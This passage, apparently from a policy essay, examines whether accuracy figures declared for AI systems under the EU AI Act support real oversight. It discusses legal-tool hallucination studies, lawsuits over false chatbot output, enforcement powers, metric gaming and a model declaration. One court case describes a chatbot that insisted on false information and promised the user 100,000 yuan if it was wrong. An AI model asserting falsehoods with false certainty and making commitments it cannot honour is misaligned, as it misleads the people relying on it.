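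Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested both companies' tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered their plan in advance, which prevented them from changing the measure after seeing the results. Of their 202 questions, some were ordinary research questions, some depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, some asked for simple facts, and some contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had joined the majority.

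The researchers read the answers and the sources cited in them. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and properly supported, and as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and answers without proper citations as incomplete. A second person labelled a sample of the answers and agreed with the original labels 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

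| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 17% | More than 60% |

GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more often than the specialised tools did. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers.

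The results depended on which tools the researchers could access. Thomson Reuters initially refused to let them use its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study tested its Ask Practical Law AI instead, which searches a narrower collection of practical guides. After critics called this comparison unfair, the company gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

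Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy and that the study's questions differed from those its customers usually ask. Both figures could be right, because the researchers had included questions meant to expose errors, and a company that did not count incomplete answers as failures would get a higher figure from the same output. But outsiders could not check the 90% without the company's questions and marking rules.

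LexisNexis replied that it had promised reliable linked citations, not perfect answers. A link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence it is cited for. The advertisement could therefore be literally true of the links even though one answer in six was a hallucination by the researchers' definition. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" would probably have expected more than working links.

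These results are more than two years old, and the products have changed. A newer test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, found much smaller differences. In its October 2025 report on legal research, three specialised tools and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers scored 69%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the report does not show whether their tools have improved.

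### What made a claim checkable

To check a claim, an outsider needs a defined metric, access to the product and a way to recognise an error. The published claims differ greatly on all three.

| Claim | Is the metric defined? | Can outsiders test the product? | How can they recognise an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado's 98% | Yes, the share of texts sorted correctly | Yes | They know who or what wrote each text |
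| Pieces' 1 in 100,000 | No, the advertised rate has no unit | Only with patient records | Clinicians compare summaries with records |
| LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" citations | Only loosely | Yes, with a subscription | Lawyers read the cited cases |
| Anthropic's 0.57 | Yes | Yes, through Fable 5.1 | They compare answers with a reference |
| OpenAI's tests on reported errors | Yes | The model, but not the private conversations | They would have to check each claim |

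Because the legal tools' output was open-ended, the Stanford researchers tested them by writing their own definition of an error and having people with legal training apply it to hundreds of answers. They could test the claim "hallucination-free" this way because it was close to absolute, so a handful of clear hallucinations is enough to refute it, even if people disagree about borderline cases. If LexisNexis had claimed that 85% of its answers were free of hallucinations, the 17% hallucination rate the study found would not have refuted it. With 202 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 23%, which includes the 15% that such a claim allows.

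Moderate claims are therefore more likely to be true but harder to disprove, and checking them requires close agreement on what counts as an error. Claims of very low error rates are hard to confirm. An outsider could have refuted Pieces' claim by finding a few severe errors in a few thousand summaries, but finding none would have been very weak evidence that the claim was true.

### Court cases about false output

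People have also sued over individual false answers. In these cases, general warnings have sometimes helped the provider, and published accuracy figures have not been decisive.

In the United States, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely claimed that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Considering the warnings in the conversation and in OpenAI's terms, the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and Riehl himself had not believed it. The court noted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and found no evidence that the company had been negligent. It also found no harm to Walters that would justify damages.

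Cai reports in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that the Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a similar result. A chatbot gave a student false information about a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation. The court held that the promise did not bind the provider, because an AI system is not a legal person. It treated the chatbot as a service, so the provider was liable only if at fault. The claim failed because the provider had warned users about the system's limits and taken steps to reduce hallucinations, and the student had shown no actual harm.

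In a German case with the opposite outcome, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order in September 2025 against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok had falsely claimed on the social network X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a campaign group. The court attributed the statement to xAI and prohibited the company from repeating it.

The results differed partly because the claimants wanted different things. Walters and the student asked for money, and the courts examined fault and harm. Campact wanted the false statement to stop, and German law allows a court to order that without proof of fault. A careful provider with prominent warnings can therefore still be ordered to prevent a particular false statement.

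The warnings that helped OpenAI and the Chinese provider were general. A sentence such as "this system can make mistakes" is true of every language model, and no test could disprove it. But Pieces and Workado got into trouble over precise figures. So where publishing a figure is voluntary, a cautious company may prefer a broad warning to a number that someone could test.

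## Can a declared figure support meaningful oversight?

Oversight is meaningful if someone other than the provider can use the declaration to choose between systems, detect that a system performs worse than declared, or impose a consequence when it does. The table shows what five possible overseers could do about the benefits assistant or a similar system once the accuracy duty applies.

| Overseer | What it can demand | Can it repeat the test? | What it can impose |
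|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the benefits office) | The instructions for use, and whatever its contract adds | Only on its own files, unless the provider shares the test | It can stop using the system and enforce its contract |
| Notified body, if one is involved | The technical file, the data and further tests | Yes | It can refuse a certificate |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation, data sets and, as a last resort, source code | Yes | Corrections, withdrawal from the market and fines |
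| Court | Evidence from the parties | Through an expert | Compensation or an order |
| Applicant | An explanation of the decision | No | Nothing directly, but the applicant can complain or sue |

### The deployer

An office can use declarations to choose a product only if it sees them before it buys. Annex VIII of the Act helps, because providers of most Annex III systems must put their instructions for use in a public EU database. The main exceptions are in law enforcement and migration. But the Act doesn't require two providers of benefits assistants to use the same metric or similar files, so their figures may not be comparable.

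After buying the assistant, the office can monitor its accuracy against the declared figure. However, the office's duty to stop using it depends on a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a shortfall in accuracy is not automatically such a risk. If the share of correct summaries fell from 96% to 90%, the office would have to judge for itself whether wrongful refusals had become likely enough to count as one.

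The Act also gives the office no right to a refund. The office would probably have to rely on its contract for that, which could include the declared figure, the method for checking it and a right to terminate if the assistant falls short.

### Checks before sale

Notified bodies are independent organisations that check certain products before sale. They can examine the provider's data, ask for more tests and run tests themselves. A melanoma detector would often need this check because it is a medical device.

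The benefits assistant would not need an outside assessment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance if they keep documentation that demonstrates it. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems whose assessment can involve a notified body. The first outsider to examine the assistant's accuracy figure may therefore be a customer.

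Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer of a high-risk system can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. No accuracy standard exists yet, so manufacturers of these systems cannot currently use this option.

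A reviewer can find some problems without rerunning any tests. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, list four accuracy problems that show up in a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire:

- The company has no accuracy metric, or uses one that doesn't suit the system.
- It has no absolute threshold. "Better than the baseline" does not count.
- It has tested the system only in laboratory conditions.
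- It does not monitor accuracy in use.

The researchers, who work for the travel technology company Amadeus, built software to detect these and other compliance gaps. It reached an F1 score of 0.83 at identifying the type of gap, but was tested on only 41 answers about nine systems. The researchers apply the third problem only to classifiers and similar systems, although a generative system can also do well in the laboratory and badly in an office. Such a review can show that a provider has no threshold, but it can't show whether the provider's 96% figure is true.

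### Authorities after sale

Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where they need it for their work. They can get the source code only if it is necessary for assessing compliance and other tests have been exhausted or proved insufficient. An authority could therefore rerun the provider's test if the provider had kept the tested version of the system and the grader's instructions.

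The authority could also test the assistant on new files. Suppose the provider declares that 96% of summaries are correct, and the authority grades 200 summaries and finds 180 correct. The 95% confidence interval is about 85% to 93%, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the declaration says only "96% accurate", the provider can reply that it was counting correct statements rather than correct summaries.

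It is harder for an authority to show that a truthful figure is too low, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Some authorities are starting to give guidance. The *Accuracy guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has sections on selecting metrics and on uncertainty.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, may supervise the benefits assistant. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has supervised most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model. A national authority would still supervise the benefits office.

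The AI Office can inspect premises, order a provider to give it access to a system, and appoint outside experts. It can also charge a provider up to 5% of the provider's average daily income or turnover for each day the provider fails to comply. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. It must publish its decisions on breaches, including the provider's name and any penalty, which would also help other customers.

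*Chapter XII* of the EU AI Act caps fines at a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized companies and to the slightly bigger ones that the Act calls small mid-caps.

| Provider | Maximum for breaching a provider's duties (€15 million or 3%) | Maximum for misleading an authority that asks for information (€7.5 million or 1%) |
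|---|---|---|
| Small company, €20 million turnover | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| Larger company, €200 million turnover | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Very large company, €10 billion turnover | €300 million | €100 million |

An authority must consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, whether the provider acted intentionally and whether it reported the problem itself. Each country decides whether and how much to fine public bodies, so a benefits office that ignored its own duties might not face a fine.

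### Courts

Suing over a wrong output is difficult. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that the EU's new product liability directive covers software, but that claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and causation. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made proof easier in fault-based cases.

The directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss. It could therefore help a patient if a detector missed their cancer, but probably not an applicant who wrongly lost a benefit.

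A true declaration could make the patient's case harder. If the instructions state that the detector finds 75% of melanomas, one missed melanoma is consistent with the declaration. The patient would need evidence that the detector finds fewer than 75%, or that 75% is too low for the detector's purpose. A false declaration would help the patient more, because the directive lets courts presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.

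### Applicants

Under Article 86 of the Act, an applicant who believes that a decision harmed their fundamental rights can ask the office to explain what role the assistant played and the main reasons for the decision. The article does not mention accuracy. The applicant could look up the instructions in the EU database, but an average accuracy figure would not show whether the assistant got their file right.

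*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) examines how models with similar overall accuracy can give different results for the same person. Suppose the provider trains ten versions of the assistant, each of which recommends the right decision in 95% of cases. If seven versions would grant one person's claim and three would refuse it, the recommendation depends partly on which version the provider happened to sell. An applicant could use evidence of this disagreement in an appeal, but the Act doesn't expressly require the provider to produce it.

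Applicants can also complain to an authority, and the AI Office may use its powers in response. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. These bodies are better placed than a single applicant to notice if, for example, the assistant makes more mistakes about people with disabilities.

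### The sceptical argument

These powers are of little use if the declaration itself means nothing. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The provider chooses the metric, the test and the threshold.
2. For an open-ended task, many different choices are defensible.
3. For almost any system, some combination of defensible choices gives a figure above the threshold.
4. A provider can therefore truthfully declare almost any system accurate, and the declaration does not help anyone tell good systems from bad ones.

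Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not go this far, but they identify four choices that involve both technical and value judgements: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them and setting thresholds.

Suppose the assistant summarises 400 typed and 100 handwritten files, with 20 statements in each summary. Of the 10,000 statements, 200 are false, spread over 100 summaries. Another 60 summaries omit an important fact. The remaining 340 summaries have neither problem, and 300 of them are of typed files.

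| Choice | A lenient option | A strict option |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a metric | Share of statements that are true: 98% | Share of summaries with no false statement: 80% |
| Balancing metrics | Average of true statements (98%) and summaries with no omission (88%): 93% | Share of summaries with neither problem: 68% |
| Measuring | Summaries with neither problem, typed files only: 75% | The same metric, handwritten files only: 40% |
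| Setting a threshold | 95% of statements true: pass | 95% of summaries with neither problem: fail |

A provider can give one kind of error more weight than another, but this assumes that their harms can be measured on the same scale. Reporting each metric separately is more transparent than combining them, but the provider then has to decide how good each result must be. If the provider wants the test files to reflect several characteristics at once, such as handwriting, language and disability, it needs a very large sample. Otherwise it may have too few handwritten files from people with disabilities to notice a problem.

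Setting a threshold is difficult even when people already do the task, because the system could be compared with an average person or the best one. The right threshold also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate. They want providers to document their reasoning for all four choices.

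A related objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. If offices buy the assistant with the highest share of true statements, a provider can raise its score by adding trivial ones. Adding 25 such statements to the summary with 14 true statements and one false one would raise its score from 93% to 97.5%, but the false statement would remain and be harder to spot.

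*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a broader "accuracy paradox", arguing that focusing too narrowly on accuracy can make a system seem more authoritative, so that users trust it too much and check it less. The argument is mainly conceptual, but it fits the earlier calculation in which a more accurate assistant led to more errors because caseworkers became less careful.

### Replies to the sceptic

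The third premise is too strong. If 30% of the assistant's statements were false, it would be hard to find a defensible metric that gave 95% accuracy. An authority or court can also decide that the provider's metric or threshold was inappropriate.

A declared accuracy figure is easier to scrutinise when the system has a narrow intended purpose. If a provider sells an assistant to caseworkers who won't read the whole file, it can hardly defend a metric that ignores omissions. The grounds for challenging a metric are much weaker when the system's purpose is vague.

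The risk of a fine or a lawsuit should also discourage false declarations, though perhaps not by much. If authorities caught one false declaration in fifty, the small company above, whose maximum fine is €600,000, would pay an average of at most €12,000 per false declaration. Fines deter true but flattering figures even less.

The most convincing reply is that even an imperfect metric can reveal changes over time. The share of true statements ignores omissions, but if it falls from 98% to 95% on comparable files, false statements have become two and a half times as common. The office can act on that without agreeing that the metric was the best choice. But the comparison works only if the definition of an error, the grader and the mix of files stay the same, so a provider that changes any of them should test at least one version both ways and report both figures.

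### A minimum based on human performance

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) proposes limiting the provider's choice of threshold. The paper is from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, but CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

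Schnurr's main recommendations on accuracy are:

- A high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as a commonly used non-AI system if that is better than people.
- If other AI systems already do the task, they should count too, but only once their level of accuracy has been established for a reasonable time. One exceptional new product should not immediately make all the others unlawful.
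- Systems that meet this minimum could be presumed to comply. A provider whose system falls below it would have to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.
- Each area of use should have its own guidance or standards on metrics, test procedures and test sets.
- If nobody can measure accuracy with accepted metrics, authorities should decide case by case whether the system is accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its users.

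The proposal has some basis in the Act, since the recital on accuracy refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Shifting the burden of proof would also help authorities, because they would no longer have to show why a particular figure was too low.

For the benefits assistant, someone would have to ask caseworkers to summarise the same files and grade their summaries in the same way. The assistant might make fewer false statements than caseworkers but omit dependent children more often, and the provider would still have to decide which error mattered more. The minimum would therefore work best with a shared test set for benefits files, which would also specify the metric.

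The last recommendation is the weakest for open-ended output. It focuses on risks to users, but the person most at risk from a bad summary is the applicant, who never uses the assistant. Case-by-case decisions would also bring back much of the uncertainty that the minimum is meant to remove.

### Uses outside the duty

Li and colleagues also argue that the accuracy duty misses uses where errors may matter most, because it applies only to high-risk systems. In one of their examples, a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. In another, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. General chatbots and airline customer service tools are not normally classified as high-risk.

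They overstate the gap somewhat by treating the duty as limited to Annex III, when it also covers AI in products such as medical devices. But they are right that the duty leaves out many systems with very large numbers of users.

Extending the duty to general chatbots would be difficult. Users would learn very little from a single accuracy figure covering recipes, legal questions and medical advice, and the provider would have even more choices to make than with the benefits assistant. Separate figures for a few important uses, such as health questions, would be more informative. The airline's chatbot would be easier to cover, because its task is narrow and the airline knows its own refund rules.

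### What happened with fuel consumption

For decades, car makers in the EU have declared fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions measured in a standard laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared these figures with data from drivers and leasing companies. It found that the average gap between declared and real-world emissions grew from less than 10% in 2001 to about 40% by the mid-2010s.

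Part of the reason was that a low declared figure had become valuable to makers. From 2009 the EU set emission targets for each maker's new cars, with fines for missing them, and many countries taxed cars according to their declared emissions. Makers could lower the figure by exploiting tolerances in the test, for example in how they prepared the test car, without saving drivers any fuel.

The EU made three main changes. In 2017 it began introducing a more realistic laboratory test. New rules in 2020 let the Commission test cars itself and fine makers up to €30,000 per car for breaking the approval rules. Since 2021 new cars have had to carry a device that records how much fuel they use, and makers pass the data to the Commission. In 2024 the Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more on the road than in the new test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half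 times as much as declared.

Vehicle makers still have some reason to optimise for laboratory tests, because their targets depend on laboratory figures. But they now know that others can repeat their tests and that the gap between laboratory and road results will become public.

Regulators of AI systems could copy the independent tests and the reporting of results from actual use. The meter is harder to copy because a car can record litres automatically, while someone has to judge whether a summary is right. The nearest equivalent would be for offices to check a sample each month and send the results to the provider and the authority. Benefits assistants also lack a common test like the one cars had from the start, which at least let buyers compare models.

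### A weak and a strong declaration

The provider of the benefits assistant might write only this in its instructions:

"The assistant summarises benefits files with 96% accuracy."

An office could not check the declared figure, because it doesn't know what the provider counted. An authority could find out by demanding the technical file. Applicants and most offices cannot demand the file, so they depend much more on the wording of the declaration.

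A stronger declaration could look like this. The figures are invented.

| Item | What the provider declares | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3.2, tested in October 2027 | An authority, to check that the provider tested the version it sells |
| Task | Summarising a file for a caseworker who will not read all of it | A court, to decide what the provider promised |
| Population | 250 typed and 250 handwritten files, drawn at random from 12 offices | An office, to see whether its own files are similar |
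| Unit | One whole summary | An authority or an office, to count in the same way |
| Metric | Correct if the file supports every statement and no fact on the attached list of essential facts is missing | An authority, to repeat the test |
| Grader | Two independent caseworkers, with a third deciding when they disagreed | An authority, or a notified body for a system that needs one, to judge the quality of the test |
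| Result and interval | Typed: 235 of 250 correct, or 94% (90% to 96%). Handwritten: 205 of 250, or 82% (77% to 86%) | An office, to choose a product and notice a shortfall |
| Severe errors | 3 of 500 summaries had an error that could have changed the decision (0.2% to 1.7%) | An applicant's adviser, to argue for a full review of the file |
| Abstentions | The assistant marked a fact as unreadable in 10 typed and 30 handwritten files. This counted as an error if a caseworker could read it | An office, to plan how much manual work remains |
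| Conditions | Files of up to 80 pages, in one language, under the benefit rules for 2027 | A court, to decide whether the office or the provider was responsible |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the model, prompt, document reader or benefit rules change | An office, to demand a new figure |

Grading at ten minutes per summary would take the two caseworkers about 167 hours in total. The declaration would still not show whether a particular summary was right, or how well caseworkers catch the assistant's mistakes.

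The Act doesn't clearly require most of this detail, and the provider has commercial reasons to leave it out. Its 94% and 82% would look worse in the EU database than a competitor's unexplained 96%, and every extra line gives customers and authorities something else to check. A benefits office could change that by requiring the same items from every bidder in its tender.
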